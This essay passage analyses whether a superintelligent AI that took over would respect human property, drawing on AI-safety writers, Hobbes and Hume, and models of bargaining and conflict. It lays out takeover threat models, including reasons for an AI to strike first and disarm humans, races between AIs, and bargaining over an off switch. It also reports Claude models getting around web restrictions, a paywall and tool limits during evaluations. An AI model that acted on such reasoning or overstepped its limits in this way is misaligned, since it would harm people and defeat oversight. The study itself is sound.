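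The most important assumption is that human holdings don't grow. People who own farms and houses would see their share of the total shrink as the table describes, but shareholders in the AI economy might keep theirs. If they held half of everything and reinvested their profits, their half would double along with the rest, and taking it would always be worth one full doubling. The heirs in Trammell and Patel's essay are in this position, as are Assadi's rentiers if they own the computing companies and don't spend all the income.

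### More than one AI

The formula also assumes that a single AI holds everything humans don't. In a society of AIs, the same human property is larger relative to what each AI has.

Suppose humans hold 10 percent of the total and a single dominant AI holds the other 90. With a doubling time of one year, taking the human share gives the AI the equivalent of eight weeks' growth, as given above. If ten equal AIs instead hold 9 percent each, one that took all the human property would go from 9 percent to 19. It would otherwise take about 13 months to grow that much, and its rivals would have grown too by then.

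An AI among many therefore has more to gain by robbing humans than a single dominant AI does, although it also has other AIs to fear. If all ten AIs joined in and divided the proceeds, the gain would be smaller. Each one's share would rise from 9 percent to 10, which is again worth eight weeks, and none would gain relative to the others.

### When growth stops

An AI can make up for leaving humans their share with days of growth only while its economy still has room to grow. An economy that started from the 20 terawatts people use today and doubled every year would need all of the Sun's light after 44 years. From then on, an AI that left the Earth in sunlight would permanently have 4.5 parts in ten billion less energy than it could have had. Over the roughly five billion years the Sun has left, the loss would add up to a little more than two years of its entire output.

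An AI confined to one star would bear this permanent loss if it left the Earth alone, but the loss is still small. If people held title to half the Sun's output, however, the AI would permanently lose half its possible income by respecting their claim, and the equivalent request to Arnault would be for $85 billion instead of $77.18.

An AI that could reach other stars would weigh the gains differently. One planet's sunlight is negligible compared with billions of galaxies, but delay matters more, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. A probe that left today at nearly the speed of light could eventually get to galaxies that are now about 16 billion light years away. Each year of delay brings that limit about one light year closer. This shrinks the reachable volume by about 3 parts in 16 billion a year, or between one and two parts in a hundred billion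 a month.

These fractions can look large or small depending on how they are expressed. One commenter on the forum version of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* supposed that an AI would give up a billionth of the reachable galaxies by preserving the Earth, and that this came to one galaxy. That galaxy would contain a hundred billion stars.

### Would slight concern be enough?

In a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that if sparing people took a billionth of an AI's resources, an AI willing to give up two billionths for them would do it. He asked for numbers, and guessed that killing all humans would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. He thought that keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI down by more like a month than a year, which is consistent with that estimate.

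A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks most human societies would willingly spend much more than that on all sorts of goals, including protecting the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects AI preferences to be messy, like human ones, and sees many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that built it. He could understand someone putting the chance that it would care at 50 percent, but not at 10 percent.

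He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent, mostly because of fighting or because the AI might have other plans for the Earth. If taking the Earth would add only a billionth to an AI's resources, a slight preference would be enough to decide whether the AI preserved the planet or turned it into a data centre.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. He thinks it about 85 percent likely that an AI which had taken over would have at least some small motive to keep people alive, either because it cared or because someone else, perhaps an alien civilisation, would reward it. He thinks it about 70 percent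 likely that the AI would have such a motive and that it would be strong enough.

Greenblatt describes these as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so the percentages are speculative too. He became less optimistic in the discussion that followed, and gave a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive.

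Even an AI with such a motive might not act on it. Greenblatt gives the example of an impatient AI, to which a month's delay now matters far more than a few distant galaxies. Another AI might never get round to it. Human organisations are bad at carrying out tiny aims that would take little effort but are unrelated to their main work, and he thinks it possible, though unlikely, that a very capable AI would be too.

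### A share or a price

The commenter who brought up the galaxy had a more basic objection, that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of what you have. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples.

Greenblatt replied that he had a different kind of concern for people in mind, and the two kinds are easy to confuse. Let *W* be everything the AI could eventually have, and suppose that sparing people uses a fraction *c* of it. If the AI sets aside a fixed fraction *b* of its resources for people, it spares them whenever *b* is greater than *c*, however large *W* is. If it instead places a fixed value *v* on them, measured in stars, it spares them only if *v* is greater than *c* × *W*, and that threshold rises with *W*.

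Suppose *c* is a billionth and *W* is a billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each. Sparing people would then mean giving up a hundred billion stars. An AI willing to give up at most a million stars for them would refuse, even though it cares about them a great deal by any ordinary standard. An AI that had only the Sun would spare them if it valued them at more than a billionth of a star. So with this kind of concern, the vastness of space makes people less safe, because the AI would lose more stars through the delay.

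Greenblatt points out that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, because they care about what they do to whoever is already there as well as how the universe ends up arranged. An AI that had picked up this attitude from human writing might well behave the same way. Another commenter objected that this generalises from a single example, since humans are the only such minds anyone has been able to study. That objection seems right, and it is a reason to doubt confident predictions in either direction.

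### Caring in the wrong way

Soares thought Christiano had changed the subject, because his own post was about a completely indifferent AI. Such an AI wouldn't spare people just because keeping them alive took few resources. Soares believes that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its own values, is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole. He compares people to horses, whose numbers collapsed once cars replaced them and which survive largely because some people like them.

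Soares conceded that an AI might quite possibly care slightly about something rather like humans. But he expected it to build an improved version of the thing it cared about. He suggested that people who set out to preserve nature might decide to end the suffering of wild animals, and change nature deeply in the process. An AI fond of humanity might change humanity in a similar way, and Soares wouldn't count the result as survival.

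Yudkowsky and Soares make this their main reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI with some humanlike values differs from one that has all human values at a low weight. People could hope that an AI with all human values would get to theirs after satisfying its bigger wants, but an AI with only some humanlike values may want nothing they would recognise. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes suggested that an AI acting out of slight concern might make the Earth beautiful, save its ecosystem, maximise obedience to the law, or create lots of rewarding work for a personal assistant.

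Greenblatt answers that respect for what existing beings actually want is fairly natural for a mind to acquire, and that an AI with this respect wouldn't do anything to people that they considered as bad as death. This may be true. Christiano and Greenblatt make a good case against near-certainty that everyone would die. They give much less reason to think that people would keep what they own, because property depends on more particular wishes. For example, a farmer wants to keep a particular field, with its hedges where they are, rather than have an equally good life somewhere else.

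By Greenblatt's estimates, keeping people alive would probably delay an AI less than leaving the Earth intact. To keep people alive, the AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, move everyone into them, and then continue expanding, boiling the oceans if that helped. He thinks this would probably delay it by less than a month. Leaving the Earth intact, and doing more of the early growth in space, would delay it by less than three years, and probably less than one. Storing people as digital copies might take even fewer resources, perhaps a trillionth of the total.

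An AI willing to accept a month's delay but not a year's would therefore save the farmer but take the farm. It might later give people far more than it had taken, since Greenblatt thinks that giving up even a whole star would be a negligible loss compared with the initial delay. But the star would be a gift from the AI, unrelated to people's old property titles.

### Slight concern in a race

In a society of AIs, it might be enough for one AI to care about people, if it could pay the others to leave them alone. If sparing people costs a billionth of all resources, even a minor AI could afford that. But the price rises when the AIs are racing each other.

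Suppose two equally strong AIs each double their assets every year and will eventually divide everything in reach according to their strength. If one pauses for a month to protect the Earth, its share falls from 50 percent to about 48.6 percent. A single dominant AI would lose between one and two parts in a hundred billion from the same pause, about a billion times less. Christiano thinks competition of this kind is the most likely way for humanity to die after an AI takeover, because a few days' delay would hardly matter to AIs as a group but could determine how much each one gets.

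The AIs could avoid this by all agreeing to pause. If they couldn't trust each other to keep the agreement, an AI that cared only slightly about people would have to go on building.

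## Does a legal title restrain an AI that no one can punish?

An indifferent AI that stands to gain only a little from people's property will still take it if taking it costs nothing. Among humans, the fear of punishment puts a cost on theft, and economists usually treat that cost as a bet. A thief who expects punishment with probability *p*, and who would be worse off by *S* if it came, loses *p* × *S* on average by stealing. A self-interested agent keeps the law when

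*p* × *S* > *G*,

where *G* is again the gain from breaking it. The product *p* × *S* is the expected punishment, *P*, in the earlier inequality.

Suppose a lithium mine is worth $10 million to an AI, which could take it without a fight. The penalty needed to deter the AI grows as the chance of punishment falls.

| Chance of punishment | Penalty must be more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | $20 million |
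| 10% | $100 million |
| 1% | $1 billion |
| 0.1% | $10 billion |
| 0 | no penalty is large enough |

A legislature can make up for weak policing with harsher penalties, but only to a point, because no one can lose more than they have. If everything the AI has, including its continued operation, is worth $200 million to it, no penalty will deter it from taking property worth $10 million once the chance of punishment drops below 5 percent.

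A thief is punished only if someone notices the theft, traces it to the right culprit and imposes the penalty. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance of punishment is 51 percent. An AI that hid its tracks and resisted well enough to cut each step to 10 percent would face a one in a thousand chance of punishment. A superintelligence might not bother to hide, because if no one can impose a penalty on it, its chance of punishment is zero even when the whole theft is recorded.

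A title affects this calculation only through *p*, the chance of punishment. If two people claim the mine and no registry settles who owns it, the police may decline to act, and the chance of punishment might be 5 percent. A clear title might raise it to 60 percent. With a penalty of $50 million, the expected punishment rises from $2.5 million to $30 million, and the AI leaves the mine alone. If no one can punish the AI, the chance is zero with or without the title.

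Under this rule, a tiny risk of punishment could deter an AI that is already very rich. An AI that had all the rest of the Sun's light would gain only about 4.5 parts in ten billion by taking the Earth's share. If it saw even one chance in a billion that a stronger civilisation would strip it of everything for doing so, it would do better to leave the Earth its sunlight. But if it saw two chances in a billion that people, left alone, would destroy it by building a rival, the same arithmetic would favour disarming them. Nobody knows how to estimate chances that small, so the argument gives homeowners little reassurance.

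### Hobbes and Hume on why titles hold

Thomas Hobbes reached a similar conclusion in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that where there is no common power to fear, there is no property, and each person has whatever he can get for as long as he can keep it. He wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", so an agreement doesn't protect what someone has unless a power can enforce it.

Hobbes thought people would accept a sovereign because none of them was strong enough to do without one. Even the weakest could kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. *The Concept of Law* (1961), by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, makes a similar point, noting that even the strongest must sleep. A superintelligence running in a thousand data centres wouldn't need to sleep, and it might have no reason to want a sovereign's protection. Hobbes recognised this implication when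 he wrote, with God in mind, that dominion over everyone belongs naturally to anyone whose power is irresistible.

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume gave a gentler account of how property begins. He compared it to two men rowing a boat, who have promised each other nothing but each row because the other does. In the same way, neighbours leave each other's goods alone because each sees that he benefits from doing so as long as the other does the same. The habit spreads slowly, as people find out how much trouble they cause themselves by breaking it.

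On this account, a title can hold without any police. But either rower can stop rowing, and that possibility helps enforce the convention, as the sword does for Hobbes. In *Of Justice*, published in 1751, Hume imagined creatures living among humans who were rational but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought that the laws of humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but that the creatures could have no property. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions", he wrote.

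Hume made Yudkowsky's argument about 270 years earlier, with humans in the place of the superintelligence and weaker creatures in the place of humans. His convention of property might still hold among AIs. Whether it would also cover human property depends on whether AIs would risk their own holdings by excluding it.

Hume's real examples fit his argument less neatly than his imaginary one. He thought humans stood in this position towards animals. He wrote that Europeans' great superiority had tempted them to imagine the same about Native Americans and to throw off all restraints of justice. He also discussed women, whom many nations barred from owning anything. He wrote that men together were strong enough to maintain this tyranny, but that women were commonly able to break up the men's alliance. He credited their charm, which is a poor explanation, but the example shows that a stronger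 group can lose control if its members don't stay united. A society of AIs could divide over human property in the same way, but this wouldn't apply to a single dominant AI.

### A city that belongs to mice

Yudkowsky and Soares use a story to argue against relying on human titles in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone founds a city in which ordinary mice make all the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it. The law gives the mice most of the property and requires the human residents to obey them and use the property for their benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the mice will end up with little or no real power, and that later laws will no longer give them most of the property. They say one can predict this without knowing the day of the revolution or what government will follow it.

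The prediction is convincing because the humans can change the arrangement and would gain by doing so, while the mice can't stop them or even understand what they have lost. If AIs ran everything and humans owned everything, humans would be in a similar position to the mice.

But how long an unstable arrangement lasts matters a great deal to an owner. If the mouse laws had a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, they would have a 60 percent chance of surviving for 50 years. If the yearly chance of collapse were 10 percent, their chance of surviving that long would be about half a percent. Both cities are unstable, but a person could live out a comfortable retirement in the first. We can't tell from the story which of the two a world of human owners and AI workers would resemble.

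The story also leaves open how the change would happen. The residents might revolt and rewrite the laws, or they might keep the laws and take control of the board, writing only options they liked. In the second case, the mice would have no power but still own the city on paper. Yudkowsky and Soares predict both a loss of power and a change in the laws, but the loss of power is much more likely.

Some real owners are as helpless as the mice. A baby can inherit a house and keep it for 18 years without being able to defend it or knowing that it exists. If her uncle moves in and sells the furniture, a court can make him pay. The baby's title holds because other adults are stronger than the uncle and want courts to protect children's property. In the mouse city, everyone who could enforce the mice's title would gain by abolishing it. Human owners could be as safe as the baby if someone stronger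 than a thieving AI were willing to enforce their titles.

### When the police are AIs too

At present, owners rely mostly on other people to enforce property law. In an essay on government, which Kingston University's synopsis *David Hume* summarises, Hume observed that the governed always have more force than their rulers. Rulers can therefore rely only on opinion, including the opinion that they have a right to rule and that owners have a right to their property. A judge can't personally drag a thief out of a house, but the thief leaves because police officers and many others think the judge's order counts.

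AI could take over much of this work. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes government AI agents that could start legal proceedings, hack into protected computers, fly military drones and give orders to human soldiers and police. A head of state who wants to become a dictator now needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and civil servants, some of whom may refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that AI agents loyal only to their bosses, which they call "AI henchmen", would remove that obstacle. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz endorses a similar point by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, who expects that once humans contribute almost none of a society's capacity for violence, they will also lose control of the state.

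AI police could also be the best protection human owners have. Human officers would be no match for a superintelligent thief, but AI officers as capable as the thief might catch it, so *p* would no longer be zero. These officers would reliably protect owners only if they were loyal to the law. If they were loyal to a president, titles would last only as long as the president wanted them to. Indifferent officers would have the same reasons as the thief to take the property themselves.

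Fear of punishment can't fully explain why the AI officers would behave, because someone would have to punish them too. Other AIs could watch the officers, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that some of the most promising safety proposals use trusted AIs to monitor untrusted ones. But the trusted AIs must obey the law for some reason other than fear of punishment. Unless owners can shut the machines down themselves, their titles depend on the loyalty of whichever AI no one else can overrule.

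Relying on that loyalty is riskier with copies of an AI than with people. Suppose a town has 1,000 human officers, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being corrupt. About 50 will be corrupt, and the other 950 can arrest them. If the town instead runs 1,000 copies of one AI that has a 5 percent chance of being disloyal, there is a 5 percent chance that the whole force will be disloyal. The town could reduce this risk by using AIs from several developers, provided they didn't all go wrong in the same way.

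Even without a coup, replacing officials with AIs can leave a right without a remedy. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a prisoner who needs daily medicine to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. A warden who wants to make an example of him forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him under a federal civil rights statute for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages. He can't sue an AI warden, because the statute only allows suits against a "person". He also can't recover damages from the staff, because they were deceived, or from the state if it has strong immunity.

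### An AI that keeps the law for its own sake

The deterrence rule describes the "bad man" from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1897 lecture, who cares only about what the law will do to him. O'Keefe and colleagues say an AI henchman would be much the same, except that it would mainly worry about getting its boss into trouble. They also mention the philosopher David Luban's "very bad man", who breaks a contract, refuses to pay the fine and obstructs anyone who tries to collect it. An AI that no one can punish could act the same way.

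Hart thought the bad man was a poor guide to how law works. If a gunman demands your wallet, you may feel forced to hand it over, but you don't think you have a duty to. Many people see the law differently from a gunman's demand. Most drivers, for example, treat a red light as a reason to stop, and they criticise other drivers who don't. An observer who knew nothing of traffic rules might learn only that cars tend to stop when a light turns red. Hart called the drivers' view the internal point of view. People who take it use a rule as a standard for their own conduct and other people's, whether or not they think the rule is morally right.

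Hart thought a legal system could exist even if most citizens obeyed only out of fear or habit, as long as its officials accepted the rules about what counted as law and how to apply it. If AIs become the judges and police, the legal system will depend on their accepting those rules.

O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build AIs that at least act as if they took the internal point of view. A law-following AI would be loyal to its user but would refuse to break the law for them. It would treat the law as a limit on what it may do, however useful a crime might be. An AI with only a strong preference for legality would break the law for a large enough gain, and so would an AI that followed Thorstad's rule of discounting acts humans would probably condemn.

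Their case for designing AIs this way rests partly on how the law already treats corporations, which are also artificial and hard to watch. Besides fining corporations that break the law, states grant charters only for lawful purposes, hold directors to a duty not to break the law deliberately, and can dissolve repeat offenders. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, similarly want governments to check that AI agents will obey the law, even when ordered to break it, before giving them any official power.

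The proposal would give AIs legal duties without making them legal persons (Hernandez Delgado, 2025, *The Law-Following AI Framework*), so it doesn't depend on AIs owning anything. An AI in Idaho, for example, could have a duty to respect a farmer's title without being able to hold one itself.

An AI could give human welfare no weight and still refuse to take a farm because the law forbids it. This is an exception to the claim that titles restrain only those who can be forced to respect them. Obedience to the law protects property more directly than slight concern for humans would, since an AI with only slight concern might spare the farmer and still take the farm. But if the law changed to allow confiscation, the farmer would lose this protection, and a law-following AI might itself carry out the confiscation.

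### Does this assume that alignment works?

A legal title would mostly restrain an AI that no one can punish, but O'Keefe and colleagues write that it is difficult to design AIs that reliably obey any particular set of human constraints. They add that current training methods often fail, so AI agents may break the law even if their makers want them to keep it. An AI that does what its user wants may also break the law if that user is a criminal.

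There are reasons to think the law is a better standard for an AI to follow than a developer's own idea of good values. People largely agree on where to find the law, and courts can settle disputes about what it means. AIs can already read statutes and reason about them. The economist Robin Hanson prefers that AIs share human laws rather than human values. These advantages make it easier to say what an AI should do and to check its answers, but not much easier to ensure that it will still do what it should when no one is checking.

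It is difficult to test whether an AI accepts the law, because an AI that would break it only when nobody could correct it would pass the same tests. Testers can try to make an AI believe it could get away with a crime, but a more capable AI is more likely to recognise the deception.

Some recent incidents provide limited evidence about how well current AIs keep rules. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which its Claude models acted on real websites in ways the company did not intend. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. The form was for a police tip line, and Claude made up the tip (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access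 in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). In another case, Claude obtained a token and queried a database of Georgia vote counts normally available only for a fee (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*). It did not access or change any voter registration records.

Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal. It found most of the cases in a review of transcripts that began in July, and it has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is sure its new monitoring works. Rijo points out that the company did not say how many incidents it found or what share of runs they occurred in, so it is hard to tell how often Claude does this.

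The Georgia case is the closest to theft, but the state kept its data and lost at most a fee. Claude may have treated the fee as a technical obstacle rather than as a rule it was breaking. These cases offer little evidence about whether a superintelligence would take land or factories, but they do suggest that training does not yet make AI follow rules reliably, even at a company trying to do this and on tasks where breaking the rules gained very little.

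Research on how to do better is at an early stage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises three days of discussion among more than forty scholars and is not meant as a consensus statement.

A society of AIs could tolerate some failures in training. If law-following AIs controlled most of the force, they could punish the rest, so even an AI with no respect for the law would have a reason not to seize a lithium mine that humans own. If a single AI were dominant, no other system could make up for a failure in its training. Human titles would restrain it only if its makers had made it want to keep the law.

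## What would seizure cost a much stronger party?

Suppose an indifferent AI that no court can punish wants a chip factory. It still has to take the factory from its owners without breaking it, and then keep it. What it would use up or lose in doing so makes up *F* in the earlier inequality, plus the part of *P* that comes from the victims hitting back.

The AI first has to divert machines, energy and computing time from its own goals to the use of force. The amount depends on how well people can resist, so it shrinks as the AI's lead grows.

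Fighting can also destroy what the stronger party wants to seize. A chip factory, unlike iron ore, might not survive a war, and its owners could wreck it even if they couldn't defend it. A more capable AI might take over the building before they reached the machines. The expected loss therefore also shrinks as AI becomes more capable, though probably more slowly than the effort needed to win by force, because wrecking a factory takes much less skill than defending one.

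If human engineers run a seized factory, production stops when they flee or refuse to work, and the loss lasts until the AI has machines that can do their jobs. The former owners could also retaliate by cutting the AI's power lines or bombing its data centres, though this gets harder as the AI's advantage grows.

The effort needed to guard the factory afterwards depends on whether the thief has AI rivals. A single dominant AI has no one to guard against once it has disarmed the humans. In a society of AIs, others as capable as the thief may want the factory, and a huge lead over humans does not make those rivals weaker.

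### Producing or fighting

*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) surveys models in which each side divides its resources between producing goods and making weapons. Weapons produce nothing useful, but they affect who ends up with the goods. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) argues that conflict costs considerably more than the inefficiencies economists traditionally measure.

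The standard contest formula gives side 1's chance of winning when the two sides commit forces *G*₁ and *G*₂:

*p*₁ = *G*₁ᵐ / (*G*₁ᵐ + *G*₂ᵐ).

The exponent *m* measures how decisive an advantage in force is. A side with a hundred times the force of its opponent wins 91 percent of the time if *m* is ½, 99 percent if *m* is 1, and 99.99 percent if *m* is 2.

The formula takes the forces as given, but each side chooses how much to commit. In one model Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe, the winner takes everything that both sides produce. If *m* is 1 and one side is up to three times as rich as the other, both choose the same amount of weaponry and can expect the same income. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this tendency the paradox of power. In *The Paradox of Power*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith explain that the poorer side has good reason to fight harder, and that the richer side gains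 relative to it only when conflict is decisive enough.

The paradox weakens when the gap is very large. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources and humans have 1, with *m* still equal to 1. Humans do best to put their whole unit into fighting, because the AI owns nearly everything they could win. The AI has to balance safety against output. The table allows for better weapons by multiplying each side's force by a weight before comparing the two. This is a version of the formula that the economists Grossman and Kim used to separate attack from defence.

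| Effect of one unit of AI force, compared with one human unit | AI resources spent on force | Humans' chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9% | 10% |
| 100 times | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 times | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With equal weapons, an opponent with a hundredth of the AI's resources would win a tenth of the time. The AI could reduce that risk by arming more heavily, but it would give up more output than the extra safety was worth. Each hundredfold improvement in the AI's weapons cuts both the spending and the risk to about a tenth. A superintelligence might have an advantage far beyond the table's bottom row, and then the spending and risk would hardly affect its decision.

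### Surrendering and keeping something

The standard formula has an odd feature. A side with no weapons loses everything to an opponent with a single rifle, so each side always arms. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that it therefore never predicts peace or surrender, though both happen. He proposed a formula that depends on the difference between the forces instead of their ratio:

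*p*₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*G*₂ − *G*₁))),

where *k* says how much each extra unit of force matters. The result can be a chance of winning everything or a share of the prize. A side that commits nothing now keeps a share.

In Hirshleifer's lopsided example, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, and *k* is 0.04. The first side commits about 66 units of effort and gets 93.3 percent of the prize. The second gives up but still keeps 6.7 percent. Hirshleifer argues that even an unopposed victor has to work to find and extract the spoils, and at some point stops looking.

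Human conquerors do face this problem, and an AI would face some version of it, but it shrinks with ability. If each unit of the AI's effort counted for twice as much, and the other side still gave up, the same 66 units would leave that side about half a percent. Hirshleifer thought the difference formula suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and victors who become tired or distracted, while the ratio formula suited open battlefields, full information and weapons that never weaken. The second description sounds more like a war against a superintelligence. Land is also about the easiest property to find, so the effort of searching would protect a farmer less than someone with gold buried in the garden.

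### Keeping what it takes

Suppose an AI has taken a human-owned factory worth 100 units, and other AIs now want it. The same contest formula shows how much they would spend fighting over it. If *m* is 1 and two equal AIs compete, each spends 25 units for an even chance of getting the factory, and so expects a profit of 25 units. If ten compete, each spends 9 units for a one-in-ten chance, and so expects a profit of 1 unit. Together, the ten spend 90 percent of what the factory is worth.

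The thief does better if defence is easier than attack. With two AIs and a nine-to-one advantage for whoever already holds the factory, each spends 9 units, and the thief keeps the factory 90 percent of the time, for an expected profit of 81 units. No one knows whether the defender would have such an advantage in a conflict between superintelligences.

The need to guard seized property is a weaker reason against seizure than it seems. An AI that builds its own factory also has to guard it, so guarding is a reason not to steal only if rivals are more willing to attack stolen property than property the AI made. If the AIs' convention about property didn't cover humans, a factory taken from people might be as safe as any other.

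Humans could also resist the first seizure, even at a loss to themselves, to deter later ones. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, suggests that small groups such as the Finns and the Chechens have fought wars they were likely to lose so that others would think them hard to subdue. In a society of AIs, people who burned their factories rather than hand them over might discourage the next AI from trying. If a single AI were dominant, there would be no next AI to discourage, and the dominant one might already be able to prevent the burning.

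### Why not settle?

Fighting wastes resources, so both sides could do better by dividing things as a war probably would have and keeping what the war would have destroyed. Fearon, a political scientist, made this the starting point for explaining war. Suppose two states can split $100 peacefully, or each pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than war.

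More generally, let *p* be side A's chance of winning, and let *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ be the two sides' costs of fighting as shares of what is at stake. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

*p* − *c*ₐ and *p* + *c*ᵦ.

This range exists whenever fighting costs something, but it can leave the weaker side with very little. Suppose the AI is side A, would win 99 percent of the time, and would spend $1 fighting over $100. It won't accept less than $98, so people can keep at most $2. If it would win 99.9 percent of the time and fighting would cost it 10 cents, they can keep at most 20 cents. People can keep at most their expected winnings from a fight plus the AI's cost of fighting, and both fall as the AI's lead grows.

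Suppose an AI could certainly take a $10 million lithium mine, but only by spending $1 million. The owner could keep at most $1 million of the mine's value, by paying the AI $9 million to stay away. Nobody would have fought and the owner would still hold formal title, but the AI would have most of the mine's value.

If taking the mine would cost the AI $11 million, it would have no credible threat and the owner could keep everything. In this model, properties that are small or hard to seize are therefore safer than valuable ones, unless the AI can take thousands of them for little more than it would spend on one.

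In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AIs that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He deliberately leaves out dramatically stronger AIs, writing that models like Fearon's have "no application to humans who step on ant-hills" because the costs of conflict fall as the gap in power grows. His analysis therefore applies to the years in which people could still fight back, when he thinks the chance of war is significant even if both sides behave rationally.

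### When the deal breaks down

One reason is that the sides may disagree about who would win. If both parties in Fearon's $100 example are sure of victory, each thinks war is worth $80, and no split can give both of them that much. They can't fix this just by talking, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Before the war of 1904–5, Russia repeatedly rejected compromises Japan offered, believing Japan would not dare attack. Japan knew more than Russia about both armies. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

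An AI that planned to win by exploiting an unknown software flaw would have the same problem, since people would patch the flaw as soon as the AI proved it existed. The AI might also prefer to look weak until it had grown stronger. Goldstein adds that test scores are a poor guide to who would win a war, that there has been no earlier war between AIs and humans to learn from, and that many people may assume AIs will always be docile and never think of bargaining with them.

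The other reason is that the stronger side may be unable to make a binding promise. Suppose humans and an AI have $100 to divide in each of two periods. A war in the first period costs each side $20, and the winner gets both sums. Humans have a 70 percent chance of winning, so war now is worth 0.7 × $200 − $20 = $120 to them. By the second period the AI will be so strong that humans would have only a 5 percent chance of winning, and a $20 war over the last $100 would leave them worse off than giving up. They know the AI could take that $100 without a fight. Even if it gives them all of the first $100, peace is worth only $100 to them, so they do better to attack in the first period.

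Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans $130 over the two periods and the AI $70 to a war, which is worth only $40 to the AI. The deal fails because nobody can make the AI pay the last $30 once it is strong. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began this way, as an attempt to stop a rival from growing stronger. The AI can follow the same reasoning and attack first.

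Goldstein expects AI power to grow quickly and in jumps. This makes such a war more likely because the parties have less time to adjust their terms than they would if the change were gradual. He recommends capping increases in AI capabilities. He also notes that an off switch is hard to bargain over because any agreement about it changes who would win. An AI that accepts an off switch has less power to enforce the rest of the deal.

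An advantage from striking first can rule out a deal even if power isn't shifting. Suppose the AI would win 80 percent of the time if it attacked first, but only 40 percent if the humans did, and each side would lose 10 percent of the total by fighting. The AI will attack unless it gets at least 70 percent, and the humans will attack unless they get at least 50, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages among states had often been this large, since rivals in 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons.

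Patience doesn't necessarily help. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe two equal sides who can fight now or settle and face each other again later. A war eliminates the loser, so the winner never has to arm again. Let *λ* be the discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 that says how much a gain next period is worth today. Both sides prefer war if the fraction of resources that would survive it is greater than

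(1 + *λ*) / (1 + *λ* + *λm*/2).

If *m* and *λ* are both 1, they fight whenever the war would destroy less than a fifth of the resources. If *λ* is 0.1, that threshold falls to about 4 percent. An AI that expected to exist for millions of years could similarly decide to disarm humans once rather than watch them forever. It would want their weapons and probably their data centres, but it wouldn't need to take their houses.

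### How much risk protects a small share?

A stronger party also has to consider what happens if it fails. Suppose humans hold a share *f* of everything and one AI holds the rest, 1 − *f*. A successful seizure would give it the whole, but with probability *q* the attempt fails and it loses everything. If seizure has no other costs, its expected result is 1 − *q*, compared with a certain 1 − *f* if it leaves people alone. The AI therefore gains by seizing only if

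*q* < *f*.

If humans hold 1 percent, a chance of failure just over 1 percent is enough to deter an AI from seizing it. If they hold half, an AI would try even with a 49 percent chance of failure.

Goldstein makes the same comparison with war damage included. If a war destroys a fraction *d* of all resources, AI gains from seizure only if (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*) is greater than 1 − *f*. The third column below uses *d* = 0.05. The last column shows how likely humans would be to win if each side's force were proportional to its holdings, *m* were 1, and one unit of AI force were worth a hundred units of human force.

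| Human share | Seizure pays below this risk of failure | The same, if war destroys 5% of everything | Humans' actual chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | never pays | 0.01% |
| 10% | 10% | 5.3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 47% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 89% | 8% |

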